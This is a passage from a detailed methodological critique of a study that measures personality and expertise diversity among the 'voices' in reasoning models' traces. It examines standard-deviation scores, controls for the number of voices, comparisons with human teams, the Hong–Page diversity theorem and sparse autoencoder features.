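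Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* against calling the text before a model's answer a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They prefer "intermediate tokens", where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces one after another. They think the usual names imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and shows users how the model reached its answer. They consider this dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research.

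*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) makes a related case from a survey of hundreds of thousands of computer science articles. It finds that human-like terms for language models are common and increasing, and argues that they narrow the questions researchers ask. It challenges several assumptions, including that human-centred tests are the right way to evaluate a model. Filling in a questionnaire about artistic interests and laziness for a paragraph of chemistry is an extreme case of using such tests.

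These criticisms apply to the claim that the model reasons through these voices. That claim requires the trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produces the answer. The criticisms don't refute the study's measurements, because the voices could differ as text whatever the model is doing internally. A reader can accurately describe how a novel's characters differ in personality, even though none of them exists.

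The sentence-rewriting example shows why faithfulness matters for counting voices. The judge found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace and one in DeepSeek-V3's, although both models settled on the same two words. Perhaps only DeepSeek-R1 weighed the alternatives, or perhaps both models did something similar internally and only one wrote it out. DeepSeek-R1's objections may also have had little influence on the final wording. Readers can't tell from the text alone which of these happened.

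Experiments can test more directly whether a model uses a step in its trace. A researcher can cut the trace short, or remove or alter the step, then let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. In this study, one could remove every turn of the critical verifier from a set of traces and compare the effect with that of removing the same amount of text by other voices. A larger drop in accuracy would show that the verifier's text helps the model more than the other text does, but not that the verifier is anything like a character.

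The best way to test whether a voice is a stable character is to examine the model's internal activity. If the verifier is one, its turns should share a pattern of activity that the planner's turns lack, even when both discuss the same molecule and neither begins with "But". The pattern should also reappear whenever the verifier speaks again. Kim and colleagues already have the tools for this comparison, but they counted active features over whole traces and did not compare voices.

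## How much the voices differ in personality

A model can make mistakes when the rest of its reasoning only affirms a misleading first idea. Kim and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. They suspected that successful reasoning models avoid it by writing in voices with different personalities, which would make disagreement more likely. To test this, they measured how much the voices in each trace differ on each of the Big Five traits.

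Their measure is the standard deviation, a common way to express how widely a set of numbers is spread around its average. For trait *j* in a trace with *N* voices, it is:

$$P_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_j\right)^2}$$

Here *v<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of voice *i* on trait *j*, and *v̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average score on that trait for all the voices in the trace. (The paper's definition of the average leaves out the division by *N*, which must be a misprint.) Each trace gets five personality diversity scores, one per trait, with no overall score. A trace with a single voice gets zero on all five.

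In the chemistry trace, the five voices scored 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1 for neuroticism, an average of 2.2. The squared distances from that average add up to 10.8. Dividing by five gives 2.16, and the square root is 1.47. The same calculation for the other traits gives these results:

| Trait | Scores of the five voices | Diversity | Diversity without the most extreme voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
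| Agreeableness | 4, 4, 3, 1, 3 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 5, 4, 3.5, 5, 2 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Neuroticism | 2, 1, 5, 2, 1 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 2, 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible diversity is 2, reached when half the voices score 1 and the other half score 5. By that standard, the voices in this trace are far apart. But because the formula squares the distances, one unusual voice can account for most of the result. Removing the struggling visualizer lowers neuroticism diversity from 1.47 to 0.50, and removing the critical verifier lowers agreeableness diversity from 1.10 to 0.50.

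### The differences between the models

Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model's diversity scores with those of its instruction-tuned counterpart, holding the number of voices constant. A positive number means the reasoning model's voices are more varied. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
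| Extraversion | 0.103 (0.075 to 0.131) | 0.253 (0.223 to 0.282) |
| Agreeableness | 0.297 (0.271 to 0.323) | 0.490 (0.462 to 0.519) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 (−0.317 to −0.265) | −0.402 (−0.435 to −0.369) |
| Neuroticism | 0.567 (0.542 to 0.592) | 0.825 (0.797 to 0.852) |
| Openness | 0.110 (0.083 to 0.137) | 0.268 (0.238 to 0.298) |

Both pairs of models show the same pattern. The reasoning models' voices vary more in neuroticism, agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and less in conscientiousness. Neuroticism has the largest difference of the five traits. Agreeableness has the next largest increase, and the increases for extraversion and openness are small. All five differences are larger for QwQ-32B.

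The size of these differences is harder to judge because the units are uncertain. The formula suggests they are points on the questionnaire's scale. With two voices, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so a difference of 0.567 would mean that DeepSeek-R1's two voices are about 1.1 points further apart on neuroticism than DeepSeek-V3's. That would be a big difference on a scale only four points long.

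Kim and colleagues mention no rescaling, but they also publish no regression table for personality, and the width of the intervals makes raw points look doubtful. Each model wrote 8,262 traces. For a plain difference between two averages of that many scores, the 95% interval extends on either side by about:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{8262}} \times s \approx 0.03\,s$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the diversity scores from one trace to the next. The published intervals extend by 0.025 to 0.033, so *s* would have to be between about 0.8 and 1.1. A score that always lies between 0 and 2 can't have a standard deviation above 1, and it only reaches 1 if half the traces score 0 and the other half score 2. Real diversity scores should vary a good deal less than that.

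The intervals would make more sense if Kim and colleagues had divided each trait's diversity scores by their standard deviation, a common step before a regression. Then *s* would be about 1 for every trait, and the five intervals would be about equally wide, as they are. This evidence isn't conclusive, because controlling for something on which the models differ, such as the number of voices, also widens the intervals. But standardised units seem more likely than raw points. If the units are standardised, DeepSeek-R1's neuroticism diversity is a little over half a standard deviation higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and converting that figure into questionnaire points would require the original data.

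Each difference has the same direction in either case. Comparisons between traits are less reliable, because standardised units put each trait on its own scale.

### Controlling for the number of voices

Diversity scores tend to rise with the number of voices even if the voices are no more varied. Suppose that the voices of every model got their scores at random from one common pool, with variance σ². The average squared diversity of a trace with *N* voices would then be:

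$$E\left[P_j^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

For voices drawn at random from the same pool, the formula gives, on average, zero for one voice, half of the pool's variance for two, two-thirds for three and four-fifths for five. The result is too low because the formula measures distances from the average of the drawn voices, which is closer to them than the pool's average is. Reasoning models' traces contain about twice as many voices as instruction-tuned models' (2.9 against 1.4, by the online essay's estimate), so they would score higher on all five traits from the number of voices alone.

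Kim and colleagues were therefore right to control for the number of voices, but they don't explain how they did it, and the method affects how well the control works. The expected score rises steeply between one voice and two and then levels off. A regression that assumes every extra voice adds the same amount will fit this curve badly, and the error could favour either kind of model. A separate baseline for each number of voices would avoid the problem.

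Single-voice traces are a problem whichever baseline is used. Their diversity is zero no matter which model wrote them, so they can't show whether one model's voices are more varied than another's. If the essay's estimate is right, most of the instruction-tuned models' traces have only one voice. For those models, the comparison therefore depends on the remaining traces, which are probably unusual, since the judge found several voices in them even though these models normally write tidy monologues. Readers can't see what those multi-voice traces look like, because the judge found only one voice in both of the worked examples from an instruction-tuned model.

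The conscientiousness result depends more than any other on these unusual traces. Before any adjustment, the reasoning models probably have more diversity in conscientiousness, because most of the other models' traces score exactly zero. "Less varied" must therefore mean less varied than the regression predicts for a trace with that many voices. That prediction depends partly on how the few multi-voice traces by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct happened to score.

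Still, a faulty control for the number of voices can't explain both the four positive differences and the one negative difference. The number of voices affects all five traits in the same way, so a faulty control should push them all in the same direction.

Trace length may also affect the personality scores. The regression for conversational behaviours adjusts for length, but the only control the paper mentions for personality is the number of voices. A longer trace gives the judge more text about each voice, which may lead to more definite answers. A voice with one short turn will probably get middling scores, while the critical verifier, which had many turns, got the most extreme scores possible on three traits. If the personality regression did adjust for length, it would have the same problem as before, because the two models in a pair may have few traces of similar length to compare.

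A simpler comparison, with fewer assumptions, would take each pair of models, keep only the problems on which both traces have the same number of voices (at least two), and compare the diversity scores directly. Most of the 8,262 problems would drop out, but probably hundreds would remain. A further comparison could use only those with traces of similar length. If the differences survived, they would be much more convincing than the published ones.

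### Disagreement scored as personality

Kim and colleagues interpret the large differences in agreeableness and neuroticism as a sign that the voices of reasoning models "more frequently disagree with and challenge one another". They interpret the lower diversity in conscientiousness as a sign that the voices are "more consistently engaged and dutiful".

A diversity score alone can't support the second interpretation. Five equally lazy voices and five equally hard-working ones would both have a conscientiousness diversity of zero, so only the average can show whether the voices are diligent. The authors add that most of DeepSeek-R1's voices were disciplined. This is easy to believe, because a text that works through a problem step by step gives the judge little reason to call anyone lazy. But the same is true of the instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-V3's single voice scored 5 for conscientiousness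 in both worked examples.

Low diversity may also simply mean that most voices score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for variety. If every voice in a trace scores 4 or 5 for conscientiousness, the diversity can't be more than 0.5.

The worked examples don't illustrate the claimed uniformity in conscientiousness very well. In the chemistry trace, conscientiousness has the second-highest diversity of the five traits, just ahead of agreeableness, because the pragmatist scored only 2. In the Countdown trace, the two voices scored 5 and 4 for conscientiousness but both scored 2 for neuroticism, the trait on which reasoning models' voices are supposed to vary most. These are only two traces, and an average over thousands can look different.

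A more basic problem with interpreting agreeableness and neuroticism is that the questionnaire partly measures disagreement and doubt directly. Half of the agreeableness score comes from the item about finding fault with others, and both neuroticism items are about nerves and stress. A passage that corrects an earlier step looks like fault-finding, and one full of "maybe" and "I'm not sure" looks nervous.

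Suppose a trace has two voices, one that calculates and one that checks. The judge gives neutral answers for the first, so it scores 3 for agreeableness. The judge strongly agrees that the checker finds fault with others and is neutral about whether the checker is trusting. The scorer reverses the answer about fault-finding, so the two answers count as 1 and 3, and the checker scores 2. The trace's agreeableness diversity is now 0.5, entirely because of the fault-finding answer. If the judge also strongly disagrees that the checker is trusting, the diversity doubles to 1.

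Corrections are also on the prompt's list of signs of a new voice, so the judge can count a correction twice, first as a reason to add a voice and then as a reason to give that voice a low score for agreeableness. It is circular to conclude from the diversity score that the voices disagree, because the disagreement helped to produce the score.

If this overlap drives the results, the differences should be largest for agreeableness and neuroticism, and they are, apart from the negative difference for conscientiousness. They should also be larger for the model that writes more doubts and objections. Kim and colleagues' figures for the negative roles in Bales's scheme (disagreement, antagonism and tension) allow a rough check. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1 is 16 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show these roles more than once, and QwQ-32B is 45 points more likely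 than its counterpart. QwQ-32B also has the larger differences in neuroticism and agreeableness diversity. But with only two pairs of models, this could easily be a coincidence, especially as QwQ-32B's differences are larger on the other traits too.

Signs of tension in a voice's turns don't always raise its neuroticism score. In the Countdown trace, the judge counted three such signs in the second voice's turns, including "Again, no luck", and none in the first voice's, but it gave both voices the same low score. A high score may require a lot of hesitation, like the visualizer's long struggle with chemical names.

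The visualizer also gives reason to doubt that neuroticism has much to do with voices challenging one another. Its high score, which accounts for almost all of the trace's diversity in neuroticism, reflects uncertainty about its own work. The critical verifier, which challenges the other voices, scored only 2.

Conflict of perspectives, the more direct measure of challenge, doesn't support the paper's interpretation for DeepSeek-R1 either. At the same trace length, only QwQ-32B showed reliably more conflict than its counterpart.

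The judge's apparent stereotype of a critic also affects the scores for extraversion and openness, even though questions about being sociable or having artistic interests have no obvious connection with correcting mistakes. The critical verifier has the lowest scores of the five voices for both traits. Without it, the openness diversity of the chemistry trace would be about half as large. The smaller differences in these traits may therefore also come from corrections.

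Because the judge answered each item separately, Kim and colleagues could easily check the agreeableness result by dropping the fault-finding item and scoring the trait on trust alone. That wouldn't work for neuroticism, because both items are about stress, but a longer questionnaire with questions about mood would help. They could also cut traces into pieces at random, group the pieces into as many pretend voices as the judge had found, and have the judge fill in the questionnaire for each. If the pretend voices differed almost as much as the original ones, the diversity scores would be weak evidence of distinct personalities.

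### The comparison with human teams

Kim and colleagues note that the pattern they found matches research on human teams. They summarize that research as showing that teams perform better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism, and worse when they vary in conscientiousness. If that is right, reasoning models would have arrived at a good team composition simply by being rewarded for correct answers.

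Kim and colleagues cite two works for using the standard deviation to measure variety in personality. In *Relating member ability and personality to work-team processes and team effectiveness* (1998), Barrick, Stewart and colleagues studied 652 employees in 51 work teams. They described each team's personality by the average score on a trait, the variance, and the lowest and highest individual scores. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so they measured variety in nearly the same way as Kim and colleagues. The other work, Mello and Rentsch's *Cognitive diversity in teams* (2015), is about differences in how team members think, not how their Big Five scores vary.

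*Personality and Team Performance* (Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2006) is a good guide to this research. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, and it includes the 51 teams. These teams did manufacturing work and had 13 members on average, and supervisors rated their effectiveness. Peeters and colleagues report that these teams did better when their members were similar in conscientiousness, which supports one part of the claimed match.

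The part about extraversion and neuroticism has less support. In 1998, Barrick and colleagues linked extraversion and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, to a team's ability to go on working together, through social cohesion. But this link seems to concern how much of each trait a team has, and it favours calm members over a mixture of calm and nervous ones. According to Peeters and colleagues, Barrick's team were also among the researchers who expected even one unstable member to harm a team.

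A study that Kim and colleagues don't cite offers better support. Neuman, Wagner and Christiansen (1999), in *The Relationship between Work-Team Personality Composition and the Job Performance of Teams*, distinguished a team's average level of a trait from how much its members differ in that trait. According to Peeters and colleagues, the study covered 82 customer-service teams of about four people each, and teams whose members differed more in extraversion and in emotional stability performed better. A later study of 59 student teams found the opposite for emotional stability.

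Peeters and colleagues combined the available results for each trait to estimate the correlation between variety in that trait and team performance, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. The estimates allow for errors in the performance ratings, and 90% confidence intervals are in brackets. Variety in neuroticism is the same as variety in emotional stability, because reversing the scale doesn't change how far apart people are.

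| Trait | Reasoning models' voices, compared with instruction-tuned models' | Correlation between variety and performance in human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | More varied | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
| Agreeableness | More varied | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.07) |
| Conscientiousness | Less varied | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.14) |
| Neuroticism | More varied | 0.02 (−0.13 to 0.16) |
| Openness | More varied | −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.12) |

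Only conscientiousness clearly fits the claim. For extraversion and neuroticism, the meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from variety, although Peeters and colleagues had expected one for extraversion. Agreeableness counts against the claim, because human teams did somewhat worse when their members varied in it, while the voices of reasoning models vary more in it than those of instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues leave agreeableness out of their comparison with human teams, though it shows one of the largest differences in their results.

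The results also depend on the kind of team. Among professional teams, Peeters and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.16 between performance and variety in extraversion, and the same for variety in emotional stability. Both intervals (−0.01 to 0.33) narrowly include zero. Someone defending the match could cite these figures. Among student teams, however, variety in emotional stability went with slightly worse performance (−0.11), and variety in extraversion made practically no difference. Peeters and colleagues drew no general conclusion about emotional stability.

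None of these estimates is very firm. Most of the overall figures for variety come from six samples with 332 teams in total, and the one for openness comes from four samples with 222. A modest benefit from varied extraversion is still possible. Even the clearest result, a correlation of −0.24, is small. It means that variety in conscientiousness accounts for about 6% of the differences in team performance. Some of that may be due to the team's average conscientiousness, because teams with less variety also tend to have higher averages.

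It is also unclear why a finding about human teams should apply to voices in a text. The researchers whom Peeters and colleagues review expected varied conscientiousness to cause conflict, and worried that members who lack it would leave the work to others. They also expected disagreeable people to disrupt cooperation. Voices in a trace don't work together for months, and they can't resent being told to do their share. For the same reason, the result for agreeableness isn't good evidence that varied voices harm a model's reasoning.

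Peeters and colleagues' results suggest that such social effects take time. In professional teams, most of which had worked together for years, average agreeableness had a correlation of 0.51 with performance. In student teams, some of which spent less than an hour together building a bridge out of newspaper, the correlation was 0.02. The two kinds of team also differ in other ways, such as their tasks and how much members depend on one another, so time may not be the only reason. But if a reasoning trace resembles any team, it is probably a short-lived one, and the meta-analysis found no evidence that varied extraversion or neuroticism helps those teams.

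The human studies also have a different purpose from the models' diversity scores. They compare teams that do the same kind of work to see whether the more varied ones perform better. The equivalent for language models would be to compare many traces by one model, on problems of similar difficulty, to see whether the traces with more varied voices more often end in the right answer.

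## How much the voices differ in expertise

The judge scores each voice on every personality trait, but it describes the voice's expertise in a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues had to turn these descriptions into numbers before they could measure how much the voices in a trace differ in expertise.

### From a description to a score

The study used EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small Google model that converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train such models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The vectors for "organic chemist" and "specialist in chemical synthesis" should be close together, with the vector for "literary critic" further away.

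Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The centroid of several vectors is their average, so its first number is the average of their first numbers, its second is the average of their second numbers, and so on.

For each trace, the study measures the cosine distance from every voice's description to the centroid and averages the results. The paper's text calls the score the "mean cosine distance", but the printed formula takes the square root of that mean:

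$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot\bar{e}}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar{e}\rVert}\right)}$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for voice *i*, *ē* is the centroid, *N* is the number of voices, and the fraction is the cosine. A trace with one voice scores zero.

Suppose a trace has two voices with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their centroid is (0.5, 0.5), at 45 degrees to each. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so each voice's cosine distance from the centroid is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and the mean distance is also 0.293. The score is the square root of that mean, 0.541.

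Taking the square root makes the score resemble the standard deviation that the study uses for personality, because cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is half the square of the ordinary distance. The root changes the size of the scores but not their order. Readers can't tell whether the published results use it.

The paper also describes the centroid as that of "all embeddings in the semantic space", which could mean every voice in the study. In that case, two voices with the same unusual expertise would get a high diversity score. But the formula is for diversity within one trace, so *ē* is probably the average of that trace's voices.

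### More voices, higher scores

The score rises with the number of voices, even if the voices are no more different from one another. The table gives the scores for voices at right angles to one another and for voices that are more alike, with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair.

| Voices | Right angles: mean distance | Right angles: after the root | Cosine 0.5: mean distance | Cosine 0.5: after the root |
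|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.541 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.423 | 0.650 | 0.184 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.743 | 0.225 | 0.475 |

Each voice makes up half of the centroid when there are two voices, so the centroid is close to each of them, but only a fifth when there are five. As with personality, the biggest jump is from one voice to two.

Kim and colleagues report that expertise diversity is 0.179 higher in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.196), and 0.250 higher in QwQ-32B's than in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's (0.231 to 0.269). They say the personality comparison controls for the number of voices, but they mention no control for it in the expertise comparison, and no supplementary table gives the regression.

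The number of voices alone could produce differences of this size. Suppose that any two voices in any model's trace have a cosine of 0.5, that every reasoning model's trace has three voices, and that 60% of the instruction-tuned models' traces have one voice and 40% have two. These voice counts are close to the online essay's estimates of 2.9 and 1.4 per trace. The reasoning models would then score 0.28 higher with the root and 0.13 higher without it, even though their voices were no more varied.

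The published intervals suggest, however, that the study did control for the number of voices. The same calculation as for personality gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.57 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Adjusting for trace length would widen the intervals, but probably not enough to explain this, because real scores should rarely come near 1. So the published differences are probably in standard deviations again. In those units, the invented example gives a gap of about 1.5, far more than the published 0.179 and 0.250. Controlling for the number of voices would explain this discrepancy.

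If that is right, the voices of reasoning models differ slightly more in expertise. The differences are about 0.2 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.567 and 0.825 for neuroticism. The control would also have the same weakness with single-voice traces as it does for personality. A better score would average the distance between each pair of voices in a trace and leave out traces with only one voice. In the table's examples, that average is the same for two, three or five voices.

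Kim and colleagues also mapped the expertise descriptions using UMAP, a method that flattens vectors with many dimensions into a picture while trying to keep similar items close together. They report that related skills lie near each other, which suggests that the embedding model handles the descriptions sensibly. But the map combines descriptions from many traces. A trace about finance and a trace about physics will fill different regions even if each contains only one kind of expertise.

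### The check against real biographies

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on human debates and compared the diversity of its expertise descriptions with the diversity of the debaters' real biographies. The rank correlation was 0.55 (0.51 to 0.59).

A correlation of this size is too weak to support a claim about any one trace. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the judge's scores would put two randomly chosen debates in the right order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages over thousands of traces could still be informative, because errors unrelated to the model largely cancel out.

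Part of the 0.55 correlation may come from the number of speakers. A debate with eight speakers will tend to score higher than one with two, whether the score is based on the judge's descriptions or on the biographies. Since the judge is good at telling large debates from small ones, the two scores would be correlated even if its descriptions of expertise were poor. Kim and colleagues mention no adjustment for this. They could calculate the correlation separately for each number of speakers.

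The check also covers only professional expertise. A biography normally gives a person's profession, and a debater who is a doctor or an economist often draws on that training. The voices in a reasoning trace have no professions, and the judge often describes them in quite different terms.

### Roles and fields of knowledge

The judge's description of a voice can cover both its field of knowledge, such as organic chemistry or tax law, and its job, such as planning or checking. Both go into the same vector, so the score can't show whether the voices differ in field, job, or both.

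In the printed examples, the voices differ mostly in the jobs they do, as with the planner and the critical verifier in the chemistry trace. Kim and colleagues illustrate high diversity with a trace that combines theoretical physics, analytic reasoning, finance and creative writing, but no trace printed in the paper has such a mixture.

The descriptions also overlap with personality. According to its description, the critical verifier "skeptically re-evaluates prior assumptions", which is partly an attitude and presumably contributed to its low agreeableness score. The findings on personality diversity and expertise diversity are therefore not independent.

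Elsewhere in the study, "expertise" has a narrower meaning. When Kim and colleagues looked for features related to expertise inside a model, their prompt defined domain expertise as specialised knowledge in professional or academic fields. That definition would hardly cover a verifier's habit of checking, so the two analyses partly measure different things.

Researchers could easily separate the two meanings by asking the judge for each voice's field and job in separate answers and scoring each. If only the jobs differed, the finding would be that reasoning models divide a problem into more distinct kinds of work. That is plausible and may be important, but it is different from bringing together experts in several subjects.

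### One model in several roles

When a chemist and an economist work together, each knows things that the other doesn't. The voices in a trace all come from one model, so no voice has knowledge that the model lacks. Kim and colleagues cite pooling information as one reason why groups reason well, but the voices can't benefit from it in the usual way.

Switching roles might still help, because a model doesn't use all its knowledge at every step. Each word it writes depends on the text so far, so a passage that begins "I recall" may bring up a fact that a passage of calculation wouldn't. In the chemistry trace, for example, the associative expert recalled a benzene reaction. That knowledge was already in the model, but it could guide the later steps only after the model had written it down.

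Checking can also correct mistakes that don't come from ignorance. A model that can add may still add wrongly, and calculating again by a different method may reveal the error without any new knowledge.

The benefit shrinks when the voices make the same mistakes. If a planner makes an error in 20% of problems and a verifier misses 20% of those errors, 4% of problems end with an uncorrected error. But if every error comes from a false belief that both voices share, the verifier will miss them all and the figure stays at 20%. The verifier also reads the planner's reasoning before it responds, so it may repeat a confident mistake.

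The change of role may also be superficial. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites research in which reasoning models often settled on repetitive strategies and struggled to generalise. In the Countdown trace, for instance, the second voice repeatedly calls for a new approach but never suggests multiplying.

### The theory of diverse problem solvers

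Kim and colleagues cite several works for the general claim that diversity improves problem solving. One is Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which presents a well-known mathematical model. Hong and Page asked whether an organisation should hire the people who do best on a test or a random selection of capable applicants. They argued that "diversity trumps ability" under certain conditions, meaning that the random group does better.

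The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model, called agents, are simple search procedures. Each agent has a way of representing a problem, called a perspective, and a way of searching for better solutions, called a heuristic. (A "perspective" in this sense is not a voice.) An agent gets stuck when none of the alternatives it considers is better than its current solution, and a group gets stuck only at a solution where every member would get stuck.

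In Hong and Page's main simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent tries three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 points, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from there, and the group stops once no agent can find a higher value. Hong and Page compared groups of the agents that did best alone with random groups. The table gives the average value the groups reached over 50 trials.

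| Group size and longest possible distance | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 12 points | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, 12 points | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, 20 points | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won narrowly each time. Their members were also only slightly less able than the best agents. In one run Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

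Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which makes these assumptions:

- An agent never ends up with a worse solution than it started with.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can make progress.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best agents chosen from a much larger pool.

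The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts of the argument. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she found that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails when different solutions can have the same value, and trivial once corrected. To explain the proof, she imagines six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will produce the best agent far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that agent. Copies add nothing in this model because each gets stuck where the first one did. The theorem therefore compares all the agents with a single agent, so it is unsurprising that the full group does better.

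Thompson objects that randomness rather than diversity explains the simulation's result. Hong and Page measured diversity by how often two agents have different numbers in the same position. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Two replies defend Hong and Page. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that diversity does explain the random groups' success, and that the dispute shows the need for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but considers the point about randomisation valuable.

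The lists of agents that Thompson printed support the first reply. The ten best agents in that run together use only 10 of the 20 possible distances, while the ten random agents use 19. A group that tries more distances is less likely to get stuck, so variety helps, but Hong and Page's measure captures it badly. For example, it counts the agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they try the same three distances and get stuck at the same points.

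None of this shows how often diversity beats ability in practice. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

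Kim and colleagues need only the idea that different methods get stuck in different places, which Thompson doesn't dispute. They don't need the stronger claim that diversity beats ability, because they don't compare able voices with varied ones. Methods can differ in this way without knowledge of different fields. All the agents in Hong and Page's main simulation represent the problem in the same way and differ only in how they search. A planner and a verifier could be useful in the same sense, and since they come from one model, they should have little trouble understanding each other.

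But Hong and Page assume that some agent can always make progress when another is stuck. It is unclear whether this holds for the voices of a single model. Different descriptions of the voices don't show that it does, just as different numbers in each position don't guarantee that two agents search differently. The two voices in the Countdown trace have different descriptions, but they got stuck in the same place.

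A direct test would start from traces that have gone wrong. Researchers could stop each one at the same point and have the model continue several times as the planner, several times as the verifier, and several times without a role. The continuations without a role are important because a language model, unlike Hong and Page's agents, can produce something different on each attempt. The roles would matter only if switching between them rescued more traces than the same number of attempts without a role.

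## Personality and expertise features inside the model

A judge model produced the personality profiles and expertise descriptions from finished text. Kim and colleagues also looked for the same kind of variety in the internal activity of language models. They mostly studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on text written by DeepSeek-R1. It is easier to examine than DeepSeek-R1 because it is much smaller.

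### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token it reads or writes as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, and it uses each number for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of features. The one in the study has 32,768 features, eight times as many as there are numbers in the list, but only a few are active on any one token. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the standard equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

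$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers for one token, and *z* contains the strength of each feature. The function σ sets low values to zero, which leaves most features inactive. In the second equation, each feature has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying these vectors by the features' strengths and adding them up gives *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the original list. The matrices *W* and the constants *b* are what the autoencoder learns. Its training minimises:

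$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse, and the second counts the active features. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer active features. Penalizing active features tends to produce features that are easier to interpret, such as one that is active on legal language and another on computer code.

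### Sorting features by their descriptions

The study's autoencoder reads layer 15 of the model and belongs to a family made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up features, catalogues the family as *Llama Scope R1*. Training gives the features numbers but no names. GPT-4o-mini had written a one-line description of each feature, based on the pieces of text that activate it most strongly.

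Kim and colleagues then had another model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, score every description from 0 to 100 for relevance to personality traits and to domain expertise. Using a threshold of 50, they identified 5,455 personality features and 15,436 expertise features, about 17% and 47% of the total.

These classes are very broad. The prompt for expertise includes "specialized terminology and concepts", so a feature for almost any technical vocabulary qualifies. The prompt for personality includes risk-taking, competitiveness and intellectual curiosity alongside the Big Five. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite received only the description of each feature, not the text that activates it. An error in GPT-4o-mini's description could therefore make the classification wrong too, and the study's methods include no human check of these labels.

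### Coverage and entropy

Kim and colleagues used two measures of variety, which they calculated separately for personality and expertise features. Coverage is the number of different features in the class that are active at least once in a trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activations are spread over those features. If feature *f* is active on *a<sub>f</sub>* tokens, its share *p<sub>f</sub>* is *a<sub>f</sub>* divided by the sum of these counts for the whole class. Shannon entropy, the standard version, is:

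$$H = -\sum_f p_f \log p_f$$

Suppose a class has only four features, and three short traces each contain 20 activations:

| Trace | Tokens that activate each feature | Coverage | Entropy (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.59 |
| C | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.69 |

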